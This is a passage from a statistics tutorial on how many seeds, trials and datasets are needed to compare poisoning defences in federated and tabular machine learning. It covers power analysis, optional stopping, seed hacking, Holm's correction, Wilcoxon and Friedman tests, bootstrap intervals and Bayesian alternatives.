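In the constructed example, s_d is 3.61 points. Detecting a true lead of one point takes about 104 trials, and detecting half a point takes about 410, since halving the difference quadruples the number. For a fixed number of trials, the formula gives the smallest difference that the test would detect 80% of the time:

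| Trials | Smallest detectable d_z | In the constructed example | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.68 | 6.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 30 | 0.53 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 0.28 | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |

These figures are for random splits of one table. For new tables, re-splitting sets a limit that extra trials can't lower.

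The last two columns are easy to confuse. An observed lead of 1.4 points over 30 trials would be significant, but if the true lead were 1.4 points, about half of all 30-trial experiments would not produce a significant result.

Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they find. If trimmed mean's true lead is 2.0 points, an experiment with 30 trials detects it about 84% of the time, and one with ten trials about 35%. With ten trials, the observed lead has to be around 2.6 points to reach significance, so most significant results will overestimate the true lead.

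Krishnamachari writes in the caption of his power plot that nearly 80 seeds are enough to detect a small effect (d = 0.2). This is probably a mistake, because his formula gives 200.

### Estimating the noise with a pilot

The formula requires an estimate of s_d before the main experiment starts. Krishnamachari suggests estimating s_d from a pilot of about ten seeds and choosing Δ on practical grounds. The pilot's mean difference is too uncertain to be a good guide to Δ.

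The estimate of s_d is uncertain too. For normally distributed differences, its relative error is roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 24% with 10 trials, 13% with 30 and 7% with 100. The required number of trials depends on the square of s_d, so its relative error is roughly twice as large. If a ten-trial pilot gave an s_d of 3.61, the true value could plausibly be from 2.5 to 6.6, and detecting one point could take from about 50 to 340 trials.

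A careful researcher plans with an upper limit for s_d. The 80% upper limit from that pilot is 4.66, which raises the plan from about 100 trials to about 170. Knopov and Shvai, who studied this approach for equivalence tests, note that it guarantees the intended power for at least 80% of pilots, but not on average over all of them. The guarantee holds only if the limit is valid, and a pilot with no collapses can make the limit far too low.

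Simulation can replace the formula when the test is not a t-test. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a training method called Simple-PAT with four baselines on their worst-case results. In one noisy environment, five seeds showed no significant difference. To check whether five seeds were enough to detect one, the paper divided each method's five results by their geometric mean, which leaves only the noise. It drew n of these values at random, with replacement, for Simple-PAT and for a baseline, multiplied the baseline's values by 1.5, and ran the Mann-Whitney test, the unpaired counterpart of the Wilcoxon test. Over 4,000 repetitions, the test detected the difference 33% of the time with 5 seeds, 69% with 10 and 84% with 15. These figures are rough because they estimate the noise from only five values, but they show that the original test was more likely to miss a 50% difference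 than to find it.

Researchers also use pilots to choose which methods to run in full, and this can bias the result. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), which tests four aggregation rules against five attacks, tried variants of some of its methods on a single seed and then reran the winners with three seeds. The paper acknowledges that this makes the winners' averages slightly optimistic. If the screening seed is also one of the three, a third of the luck that helped a variant win remains in its average. Using only new seeds for the main experiment removes this bias.

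### Where the number 30 comes from

Many researchers skip the calculation and run 30 trials. They are following a textbook rule of thumb based on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of about 30 moderately skewed observations should be close enough to normal for the usual interval to work. Researchers also customarily switch from Student's t to the normal distribution at 30, because the two multipliers then differ by only 4%. Krishnamachari calls 10 seeds a practical minimum and 30 comfortable.

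The rule addresses whether the interval formula can be trusted, not whether the interval is narrow enough to be useful. Running 30 re-splits of one table also doesn't make them independent. When the differences are very skewed, the formula can be unreliable even with 30 trials. Suppose a filter gains half a point in 98% of trials but deletes a whole class and loses 30 points in the other 2%. On average it loses about 0.1 points. Yet 55% of 30-trial experiments would contain none of these losses and would give a tight interval around a gain of half a point. With 100 trials, 13% still would.

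### Rare failures

If a defence fails in a share q of trials, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. A clean record of 30 trials is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, and a clean record of 100 with a rate of up to 3%. (The Wilson interval for no failures in 30 trials reaches 11% because it is two-sided.)

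| Trials | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 5% | Chance if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 79% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 99% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A claim that a defence fails in fewer than 1% of trials takes 299 trials without a failure.

Comparing two defences by how often they collapse also takes many trials, because a yes-or-no result is noisy. To tell a collapse rate of 10% from one of 2% with 80% power, a researcher needs about 135 trials of each method if their collapses are unrelated.

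Random trials are a slow way to find a failure that an attacker could look for. If the constructed example kept one allocation of rows to workers, there would be only 45 possible pairs of corrupt workers. Thirty random draws would miss the most damaging pair about half the time, while testing each pair once, in 45 trials, would always include it. An attacker who can choose which workers to corrupt will choose that pair, so the worst result is the relevant one, and the average over random pairs understates the danger.

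### Reporting worst cases and failed runs

The more trials an experiment has, the lower its worst score tends to be for the same defence. If trimmed mean's scores are normally distributed around 82% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the worst is about 77% on average with 5 trials, 74% with 30 and 72% with 100. A reported minimum therefore needs the number of trials beside it. By the same calculation as for clean records, a researcher can be 95% confident that at most 9.5% of further trials would score below the worst of 30.

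When excluded runs change the main figure, Krishnamachari recommends showing the results with and without them. Suppose that, in a variant of the constructed example, a filter completes 28 of its 30 trials and leads by 2.0 points in those, but crashes in the other two. If a user whose training crashed had to use a model that always gives the same answer, and that model had 50% accuracy against the baseline's 80%, each crash would count as a loss of 30 points. The filter would then trail by an average of 0.1 points over all 30 trials.

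If a defence collapses in some trials, a paper should list the seeds for those trials beside the collapse rate and its confidence interval, so that other researchers can rerun the trials and look for the cause.

### Adding seeds until p falls below 0.05

A researcher who gets p = 0.08 after 30 trials might run ten more and test again. *Big little lies*, a catalogue of ways to obtain misleading p-values, calls this optional stopping if the researcher stops as soon as the result is significant. It cites a survey in which 15.6% of respondents admitted to doing it.

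*Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* uses many imaginary laboratories, all testing an effect that does not exist, to explain why adding observations after a non-significant result produces more false positives. With eight observations each, 5% of the laboratories get a false positive. If the others add four observations and test again, some of them also get a false positive. The total can only rise, because the laboratories with false positives in the first round have already stopped. A researcher who could keep adding observations and retesting without limit would eventually reach p < 0.05.

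The false-positive rate depends on the number of looks, meaning how many times researchers test the data as they collect it. In simulations cited in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, the rate was as high as 14.3% when researchers tested after every 10 observations, up to 50. Klim McPherson showed in 1974, in work on medical trials, that ten looks raise the rate to nearly 20%. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, he also found that requiring p < 0.0107 at each of the ten looks keeps the overall rate at 5%. This works only if the researcher fixes the number and timing of the looks beforehand. With a sign-flip test on paired trials, no look before the eighth trial could pass that threshold.

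The extra data themselves are useful because they increase the chance of detecting a real difference. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* went from five seeds to fifteen after the first test found no significant difference, and then got p-values below 0.002 against all four baselines. Two rounds against four baselines make eight tests, and dividing 0.05 by eight gives a threshold of about 0.006, so the results remain significant even under this strict correction.

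Newer methods build the correction into the procedure. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) designed one, *AdaStop*, for reinforcement learning, where a single run can take days. They found that 11 of 18 papers from a 2022 conference that used one popular set of simulated robots had run each method only three to five times. AdaStop runs every method five times, tests, and adds five more runs each if the evidence is insufficient, up to a fixed maximum. In one example with a maximum of 30, five runs each were enough to separate the methods SAC and PPO on one task, but on another task the test found no difference between them even after all 30. AdaStop reports such methods as performing equally, although failing to find a difference doesn't show that they are equal. For small numbers of runs, its guarantee also applies to testing whether the two sets of scores have the same distribution,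 not whether their means are equal.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a procedure that lets a researcher check the results after every observation. Suppose a researcher has planned 30 trials and completed 20. The researcher simulates the last ten as if the two methods were equally good, applies the planned test to all 30, and repeats this many times. If nearly all the simulated experiments end in a significant result, the remaining trials are unlikely to change the result, and the researcher can stop. A separate simulation determines how large that share must be before stopping is allowed. To compensate for the extra looks, the final test uses a threshold of 0.0475 instead of 0.05. In the paper's typical examples, the procedure needed 20% to 25% fewer observations when a real difference existed, and the maximum number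 of observations had to rise by only about 2% to keep the same power. In one example, the procedure had 91% power, while an alternative based on betting odds, which also permits stopping at any time, had 44%. The examples involved hundreds of observations or more, so a researcher with a few dozen trials should first check the false-positive rate by simulation.

On a 500-row table, where 100 trials may take minutes, early stopping saves little. Fixing the number in advance and testing once is simpler.

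Choosing which seeds to report after seeing their results is worse than optional stopping. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term seed hacking for reporting only the few seeds on which a new method happens to beat the baseline. If two equally good methods had paired differences with a standard deviation of 3.61 points, the new method's best five of 30 trials would show an average lead of about 5.2 points, almost certainly with a win in each. Fixing the list of seeds in advance, such as seeds 1 to 30 for every experiment, makes seed hacking harder and helps readers rule it out.

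### Three seeds against a hundred

*Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (Peng, 2025) shows how well conclusions from three seeds hold up with 100. Bagging trains many decision trees, each on rows drawn at random with replacement, and estimates the error on each row from the trees that did not see it. The ordinary method draws as many rows as the dataset has, so the number of distinct rows varies from tree to tree. The sequential bootstrap keeps drawing until it has a fixed number of distinct rows. Peng tested whether this changes a range of error and stability measures on 12 datasets, several of them with only a few hundred rows. Peng used 100 seeds, with 50 repetitions for each.

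Of 57 comparisons of averages, 6 had p < 0.05, where chance alone would give about 3. Two of the six are exact or near duplicates of others, which leaves four separate results. Only one of those favoured the sequential bootstrap.

Peng also reported the differences for seeds 1, 25 and 50, which he describes as common defaults in earlier work. In the table, negative values favour the sequential bootstrap:

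| Dataset and measure | Seed 1 | Seed 25 | Seed 50 | Mean of the three | Mean of 100 seeds | p (100 seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringnorm, variability within tree nodes | −0.065 | −0.084 | 0.008 | −0.047 | 0.004 | 0.27 |
| Waveform, variability within tree nodes | 0.009 | −0.011 | 0.025 | 0.008 | −0.004 | 0.014 |
| Ozone, error of a second-stage model | 78.5 | −159 | −170 | −84 | −23 | 0.11 |
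| Boston, error of a second-stage model | −0.19 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.0005 |

With 100 seeds, the apparent gain on Ringnorm vanished, the one on Ozone shrank by nearly three-quarters and was not significant, and the one on Waveform reversed direction. Peng presents Boston as the most striking reversal, but whether it is a reversal depends on whether a reader counts the three seeds or averages them. Two of the three favour the sequential bootstrap, but their average already points the same way as the full result.

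The effect on Boston had a d_z of 0.34. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes about 70 seeds. If the effect were real, the average difference over three seeds would still have the wrong sign about 28% of the time. Peng considers three seeds enough for ordinary error rates but not for measures of stability or variance. For defence comparisons, that distinction matters less than the size of the difference relative to the noise. At the constructed example's d_z of 0.55, the average over three seeds would still have the wrong sign about one time in six.

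### When more test cases help more than more seeds

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) audited a reinforcement learning comparison and separated its sources of noise. The task came from XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and required a program to find and pick up a red ball while seeing only the cells in front of it. A network with memory (an LSTM) succeeded on 84% of the 64 test maps, and a smaller network without memory (an MLP) succeeded on 59%. Reveron-Fonseca trained both on the same 30 seeds, then replayed each trained network three more times on the same maps to measure how much the score changes from the randomness of play alone.

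From these runs he calculated how many paired seeds would detect a given gap with 80% power, if each network is tested once:

| Measure | 20-point gap | 10-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success rate | 3 | 11 | 43 |
| Whether the network "learned the task", yes or no | 24 | 93 | 369 |

These counts come from the formula above and imply that the standard deviation of paired differences is about 12 points for final success and about 34 points for the yes-or-no verdict, which counted a task as learned once two checks in a row reached at least 75% success. Roughly three-quarters of the variation in the verdict came from the randomness of play, and replaying the same networks changed it for 8 of the 30 LSTMs. Averaging three replays per network therefore halved the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap, from 93 to 46. For final success, most of the variation was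 between seeds, so replaying reduced the number only from 11 to 9.

Defence papers give the same kind of verdict when they count an attack as blocked if its success rate falls below, say, 10%. Reporting the success rate itself usually takes far fewer trials than reaching such a verdict.

Claims about maps outside the test set carry more uncertainty, because some maps are harder than others for every network. With 64 maps, the maps alone leave an uncertainty of about ±7 points in the MLP's success rate, however many seeds the researcher runs. Reducing that to ±5 points would take at least 140 maps. A ±5-point interval for the gap between the two networks takes 21 seeds if the claim is about these 64 maps and 178 if it is about new ones. Reveron-Fonseca recommends adding maps instead of seeds. In a defence evaluation, the test rows and datasets correspond to the maps.

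### One seed per cell

Large benchmarks often run many settings only once each. The federated-learning benchmark of Mazumdar, Rakesh and Samanta (2026) covers 500 combinations of settings, with one seed for each.

The average over many cells can be precise even then. Suppose a benchmark had the same noise as the constructed example, and each cell gave one paired difference between two defences. If the noise were independent from cell to cell, the average over 100 cells would have a standard error of 0.36 points, enough to detect a one-point difference averaged over those cells. But if the same seed fixes the same split in every cell, an unlucky split affects many cells at once, and the average is less precise.

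A single cell supports much weaker claims, because its difference would be uncertain by about ±7 points, and this uncertainty can't be estimated from a single run. Even if the two defences were equally good in all 500 cells, the largest lead would be about 11 points on average. A reader therefore can't tell whether a defence that does unusually well in one cell suits those conditions or was lucky. Repeating 20 randomly chosen cells with four more seeds each would take only 80 extra runs of each method and, if the noise is similar across cells, would measure it to within about 8%.

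### Errors that more seeds make worse

More trials make a false result caused by a design error look more convincing. Suppose trimmed mean were no better than plain averaging, but leakage from the test rows added 1.5 points to its score in every trial. With the noise of the constructed example, trimmed mean would be significantly better in a t-test in about 22% of experiments with 10 trials, 60% with 30 and 98% with 100.

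Running more seeds doesn't correct for a badly implemented or unrealistic attack, because the same problem recurs in every run, as it does when an attack is too weak to harm the undefended model. *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks in federated learning, reviewed the official code of several published attacks and found bugs that inflated their reported success. It also found that many studies assumed unrealistic attackers.

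According to *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026), which compares two ways of combining workers' updates, effects below one point are smaller than several artefacts of a federated test system. Workers' replies can arrive in a different order each time, which changes their sum because computers round at every addition. Software package versions also changed between runs until the researchers pinned them. If one method's runs all come before a package update and the other's all come after it, adding seeds will make the update's effect look like a real difference between the methods.

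In the XLand-MiniGrid audit, the 25-point gap passed every statistical check, with the LSTM winning on 29 of 30 seeds and tying on the other. But the LSTM could also count steps, which mattered because each episode ended after 32 steps and the reward fell over time. The gap was therefore weaker evidence for the value of memory than it seemed. When Reveron-Fonseca gave an MLP of the same size the step number as an extra input, it came within 3.3 points of the LSTM on new maps. This better baseline exposed a problem that running the original comparison with a thousand seeds would not have revealed.

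An unrepresentative dataset is harder to notice because the experiment itself contains no error. If the dataset is hard to poison, 100 re-splits will show very precisely that the defence withstands the attack. Testing whether it also works where the attack does more harm requires other datasets.

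## Comparing several defences, attacks and datasets at once

More datasets, attacks and defences make a study more representative, but they also multiply the number of tests. Comparing five defences with the baseline under four attacks on three datasets takes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 tests. If no defence had any effect, about 60 × 0.05 = 3 of them would give p < 0.05.

If the tests were independent, 95% of such studies would contain at least one false positive, and 35% would contain four or more. The tests are related, however, because the five defences share the same baseline runs and splits. The average number of false positives is still three, but they tend to come in groups. If plain averaging happens to do badly in the 30 trials for one attack, all five defences will look good under that attack, so five significant results may come from the same chance variation in the baseline.

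### Holm's procedure

The standard protection limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests and using the result as the threshold for all of them. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and never finds fewer significant results:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
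2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all the later ones are not significant.

Suppose the constructed example has five defences, each tested against plain averaging on the same table under one attack:

| Defence | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.005 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Yes |
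| Coordinate-wise median | 0.012 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| Neighbour filter | 0.030 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | No, so stop here |
| Distance filter | 0.041 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | No |
| Krum | 0.400 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | No |

Four defences would pass without a correction, two pass with Holm's procedure and only trimmed mean passes with Bonferroni. Holm's procedure tests the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. If Krum's p-value were 0.045, it would be below the last threshold but still not significant, because the procedure would already have stopped.

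Holm's procedure keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 0.05, even if the tests are not independent. Suppose that m₀ of the m defences are no different from the baseline. When the procedure makes its first false positive, it has already rejected at most m − m₀ hypotheses, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of these m₀ defences to have a p-value below 0.05/m₀, and the probability of that is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀ = 0.05.

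### Naming the main comparisons in advance

To correct for all 60 tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/60 = 0.0008, but trimmed mean's is 0.005. At the 0.0008 threshold, a t-test needs about 2.2 times as many trials as it does at 0.05 to detect the same difference with 80% power. A sign-flip test needs at least 12 trials to reach that threshold.

The researcher can avoid most of this tightening of the significance threshold by naming a few main comparisons before the first run. If the plan names only trimmed mean against plain averaging under the strongest attack, the threshold is 0.05. With three main comparisons, it starts at 0.0167. The paper can still report the other cells of the grid descriptively, without claims of significance. If the researcher picks the main comparisons after seeing the results, the correction no longer protects against false positives, because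 the picked comparisons may be the ones that looked best by chance.

It also helps to compare methods only with a named control, which cuts the number of tests for six methods from 15 to five. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, points out that a paper proposing a new method rarely needs to test every pair. When a study needs all the pairs, García and Herrera (2008) offer more powerful procedures than the ones Demšar describes.

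Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. Alparslan asked five questions about poisoned tables and tested each with one to five poisoned rows, which makes 25 tests. He applied Holm's procedure separately to the five tests for each question. When he corrected all 25 together, one result changed. With two poisoned rows, the p-value for the claim that these rows received more than half of TabPFN's voting weight rose from 0.022 to 0.066. Both choices are defensible, and reporting both lets readers see which conclusions depend on the choice.

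### The best of several defences

Holm's procedure corrects p-values, but the winning defence's lead still tends to be overstated. Suppose all five defences in the constructed example were no better or worse than plain averaging. Each observed lead would have a standard error of about 0.66 points, and the largest of five independent leads would average 1.16 standard errors above zero, or 0.8 points. For a claim about new tables, where the standard error is 1.92 points, the overstatement is 2.2 points. Even with unlimited seeds it would be 2.1 points, because re-splitting the same 500 rows can't show which defence merely suits those rows. Shared baseline runs and similar behaviour among the defences make these figures somewhat smaller.

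One remedy is to choose the winner with seeds 1 to 30 and report its lead from seeds 31 to 60. This removes the bias from lucky splits, but part of the lead may still be due to the particular rows in the dataset. Removing that bias requires choosing the winner on some datasets and measuring its lead on others. A paper can also avoid the problem by reporting all five leads, as long as its abstract does not give only the largest.

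Leaving out a poor result has the same effect as picking a good one. *Inclusive Federated Learning Through Compliance-Weighted Noise Allocation in Healthcare AI* (Parampottupadam, Coşğun and colleagues, 2025) simulated 16 hospitals training a shared model on medical images. The server added privacy noise to each hospital's update, with more noise for hospitals that scored lower on a security and compliance checklist. The study tested whether accuracy improves when 12 lower-scoring hospitals join four high-scoring ones, using five ways of combining the updates, including FedMedian, the coordinate-wise median.

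An earlier analysis by Parampottupadam and colleagues left out FedMedian on the grounds that it was incompatible with unequal noise. The average gain over two datasets was 6.25 points without FedMedian and 2.78 points with it, because FedMedian had lost 9 points on one dataset and 13 on the other. The researchers later rebuilt the system to add the noise before combining the updates. FedMedian then gained 6.8 points on the dataset of breast images, more than any other method. The technical reason for excluding it had seemed plausible but did not apply to the rebuilt system. The researchers now report all five methods and document the change.

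### Why trials from different datasets do not pool

With 30 trials on each of six tables, a researcher has 180 paired differences. It is tempting to put them all into one t-test. Suppose the constructed comparison is repeated on five more tables, with these average accuracies under attack:

| Table | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Neighbour filter | Trimmed mean minus plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
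| 1 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 81.2 | +2.0 |
| 2 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 75.9 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 68.0 | 72.1 | 70.3 | +4.1 |
| 4 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 90.9 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 85.5 | 87.0 | 86.1 | +1.5 |
| 6 | 77.3 | 80.3 | 78.0 | +3.0 |

Trimmed mean leads by 1.73 points on average. If the differences vary as much within every table as in the first, a t-test on all 180 differences gives an interval of 1.2 to 2.3 points and a p-value of about 0.00000001. A t-test on the six table averages gives an interval of −0.1 to 3.6 points and a p-value of 0.058.

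The pooled test counts each trial as new evidence about datasets in general, but 30 trials on table 3 only make it more certain that trimmed mean does well on that table. The pooled interval is valid for the average lead on these six tables over random re-splits, but for a claim about tables of this kind, the sample size is six. More seeds hardly help, because most of the variation is between tables. The standard deviation of the six averages is 1.73 points, and unlimited trials on each table would reduce it only to about 1.60.

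Using the dataset as the unit of analysis also solves the problem of overlapping splits. Demšar explains that repeated splits are used only to estimate each dataset's average score. The variance in the test comes from differences between datasets, so the overlap does not make the test too optimistic and needs no correction.

Parampottupadam and colleagues instead ran the five combining methods with five seeds each and pooled all 25 paired differences in a sign test and a Wilcoxon test. On the breast images, the gain from including the lower-scoring hospitals ranged from −4.1 to +6.8 points across the five methods and averaged +2.8. The sign test gave p = 0.36, and no single method had a significant gain with five seeds.

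The 25 pairs are not independent. All of them come from one dataset of 780 images, and if a seed fixes the same division of images for every method, the five differences for that seed tend to rise and fall together. Averaging over the five methods within each seed would leave at most five independent numbers, too few for a two-sided sign or Wilcoxon test to reach significance. Parampottupadam and colleagues acknowledge the low power. They list the small number of seeds as a limitation, note that accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 8.4 points, and describe the benefit as directionally consistent but not significant. They also conclude that including these hospitals never significantly harmed performance, but this is weak reassurance because even for FedMedian, which had the largest gain, the 95% interval was −4.3 to +18.0 points.

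### The Wilcoxon test over datasets

To compare two methods on several datasets, Demšar recommends averaging each method's runs on each dataset and applying the Wilcoxon test to the averages. He prefers it to the t-test because a two-point gain may not mean the same thing on an easy dataset as on a hard one, a handful of datasets is too few to check whether the differences are normally distributed, and one extreme dataset can distort the average difference.

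In the constructed example, trimmed mean loses only on table 4. That loss is the second smallest of the six differences, so the negative rank sum is 2. Three of the 64 sign patterns give a negative rank sum of 2 or less, and another three give a positive rank sum of 2 or less, so p = 6/64 = 0.094. Even with five wins in six tables, the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level.

The number of datasets limits what the test can show, just as the number of trials does on a single table:

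| Datasets | Largest rank sum for the losses that is still significant | Half-width of the 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never significant | 4.3 points |
| 5 | Never significant | 2.2 points |
| 6 | 0 (no losses) | 1.8 points |
| 8 | 3 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 8 | 1.2 points |

The last column assumes that the averages vary between datasets as much as in the constructed example. If trimmed mean's true average lead were 1.73 points, a t-test would need about ten datasets for 80% power. Results on three datasets can show that a defence works on those three, but they provide almost no statistical evidence about a fourth.

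Demšar's simulations suggest caution even with ten datasets. He repeatedly drew ten at random from a collection of 40 and compared the same pairs of learning methods on each draw. The Wilcoxon test nearly always gave lower p-values than the t-test, but when a difference was close to the significance threshold, whether it counted as significant often changed from one draw to the next. He therefore advises using as many suitable datasets as possible. His table of critical values for the sign test is slightly too lenient for small samples. It lists five wins out of five as significant at 0.05, but the exact p-value is 0.0625.

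Some papers test each dataset separately and count only the significant wins. Demšar objects that if one method beat another on each of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly, the count would be zero even though luck could not explain the result.

Alparslan treats the dataset as the unit of analysis. His main analysis covers 1,307 attacked rows for TabICL and 1,316 for TabPFN, and each model makes 16,280 predictions, but he averages the results within each of the 30 datasets and runs his Wilcoxon tests on 30 values. The sample is smaller when a question applies to only some datasets. He reports that with four or five poisoned rows, only five datasets still had any rows whose TabICL predictions withstood the attack, too few for a test on those rows to reach significance.

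Treating datasets as the unit of analysis still assumes that they are independent and represent those the claim covers. Alparslan kept only datasets on which both TabICL and TabPFN performed well without an attack. He notes that his results therefore can't show whether ordinary trained models are more or less vulnerable than these two in general.

### The Friedman test for several methods

With more than two methods, the Friedman test checks whether any of them differ. It ranks the methods within each dataset, with 1 for the best, and compares their average ranks. If there are N datasets and k methods with average ranks R₁ to R_k, the statistic is

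χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × ( R₁² + … + R_k² − k(k + 1)²/4 ).

In the constructed example, trimmed mean ranks first on four tables, second on table 2 and third on table 4. Its average rank is 1.50, compared with 1.83 for the neighbour filter and 2.67 for plain averaging. With N = 6 and k = 3,

χ² = 72/12 × (2.25 + 3.36 + 7.11 − 12) = 4.33.

The exact p-value is 0.14, so the six tables don't show that the three methods differ. With three tables, a Friedman test on three methods reaches significance only if all three tables rank the methods in the same order, which gives p = 6/216 = 0.028.

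A significant Friedman test does not identify which methods differ. That takes follow-up tests, which can detect more differences when they compare methods only with a named control instead of testing every pair. Demšar compared four versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 datasets. One version used default settings, and the other three tuned one of two settings or both. The Friedman test found a difference. A follow-up test on all six pairs required a gap of 1.25 between average ranks, but the largest gap was 1.18, so it found no significant differences. Comparing only with the default version left three tests, with p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Holm's thresholds were 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050, so two of the tuned versions were significantly better than the default.

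Another weakness of follow-up tests on average ranks is that the rank gap between two methods depends on which other methods are in the comparison, because a third method can fall between them on some datasets. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) demonstrates this with seven classifiers on 54 datasets. The difference between one pair was significant with one set of other classifiers but not with another, although the pair's accuracies were identical in both analyses. Adding a weak method to a defence paper's comparison could therefore create or remove a significant result. Running a Wilcoxon test on each planned pair and correcting with Holm's procedure avoids this, because each test uses only the scores of the two methods it compares.

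### A two-level bootstrap

A p-value over datasets still leaves the size of the average lead uncertain. A bootstrap interval can express this, provided that it resamples datasets. The two-level version also resamples the trials within each dataset:

1. Draw six tables at random from the six, with replacement. Some tables appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. For each table drawn, draw 30 of its paired differences with replacement and average them. A table that appears twice gets a separate draw each time.
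3. Average the six results.
4. Repeat these steps 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

For the constructed example, this gives an interval of roughly 0.4 to 3.1 points. Resampling only the six averages, without the second step, gives roughly 0.5 to 3.0. The second step widens the interval only slightly because the 30 trials already make each table's average fairly precise. It also counts some noise twice, since the spread of the six averages already includes the chance variation within each table. For similar reasons, Anglin's simulations of rows grouped by person gave intervals that were too wide when each person had only a few rows.

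Both bootstrap intervals exclude zero, but the t interval of −0.1 to 3.6 does not. The bootstrap intervals are too narrow here for the same reason as with few trials. With six datasets, the one-level bootstrap interval is about 30% narrower than the t interval, and adding trials within the datasets does not change that. For three to ten datasets, the t interval on the dataset averages is safer unless the differences are very skewed.

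The one-level bootstrap is more reasonable with 20 or more datasets. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked three such models, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, by corrupting the labelled table that each model reads. They used eight attacks on 24 datasets with five seeds each. For every attack, they averaged the accuracy loss over the seeds in each dataset and resampled the 24 averages. Flipping the labels of the most central 15% of rows, for instance, lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy by 3.7 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 5.5.

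They also marked which losses were significant after Holm's procedure, and these results can disagree with the confidence intervals. TabICLv2 lost 1.2 points under an attack on rows near the boundary between classes, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.2. The interval excludes zero, but the loss was not significant after the correction. Each interval is calculated for one comparison, without adjusting for the other 23.

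The 24 datasets also provide less independent evidence than 24 unrelated datasets would. Five of them describe the same 2,000 handwritten digits with different sets of features, so a model that is weak on one of the five will probably be weak on the others. A researcher can handle this by resampling the five as one group or by checking whether the conclusion holds when only one of them is kept.

### The Bayesian alternative

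*Time for a change* argues that machine-learning researchers should stop using p-values. A p-value does not give the probability that one method is better, which is what a researcher usually wants to know. Two methods are also never exactly equal, so enough data will make any difference significant, however trivial.

The paper's alternative is Bayesian. The researcher starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible true differences, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. The researcher also sets a region of practical equivalence, the range of differences too small to matter, which the paper puts at ±1 point of accuracy. The posterior gives the probability that one defence is better than the other by more than a point, that the two are practically equivalent, and that it is worse by more than a point.

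For a single table, with a prior that favours no particular value, the posterior is a Student t distribution centred on the observed mean, with the standard error from the Nadeau and Bengio correction. In the constructed example:

| Claim | Better by more than 1 point | Within 1 point | Worse by more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tables like the first (standard error 1.92) | 70% | 24% | 6% |
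| Random splits of the first table only (standard error 0.66) | 93% | 7% | Under 0.1% |

The paper suggests drawing a conclusion only when one of the probabilities exceeds 95%, a threshold that follows from treating a wrong conclusion as 20 times as bad as no conclusion. Neither row meets this threshold, but the first row is still more informative than the corrected test's p-value of 0.31.

The paper compared five classifiers in all ten pairings on 54 datasets, making 540 comparisons. The corrected t-test found no significant difference in 341 of them. The Bayesian analysis found practical equivalence in 74 of those 341 and left the others undecided. In the 199 significant comparisons, the Bayesian analysis confirmed a practical difference in 142, left 51 undecided and found practical equivalence in six.

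Across all 54 datasets, the ordinary Wilcoxon test found a difference between two nearly identical versions of a decision-tree program (p < 0.001), but a Bayesian version of the test gave a 100% probability, to three decimal places, that they were practically equivalent. A defence paper with 50 datasets could also report a statistically significant gain that is too small to matter in practice.

The Bayesian sign test, a simpler relative, can also be applied to the six constructed tables. Trimmed mean wins by more than a point on four of them, and the difference is within a point on the other two. The prior adds half an imaginary table with a difference of zero. The test then gives a 74% probability that a win for trimmed mean of more than a point is the most common outcome across tables of this kind. The probability that trimmed mean will win by more than a point on the next table is lower,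 about 62%.

The main advantage of the Bayesian approach is that it can support a claim of equivalence and takes the size of the difference into account. However, a frequentist equivalence test with the same margin can do this too, and in the single-table case both approaches use the same numbers. The choice of margin is as easy to abuse as in any equivalence test. The paper also concedes that turning the three probabilities into automatic decisions reintroduces some of the black-and-white thinking it criticises.

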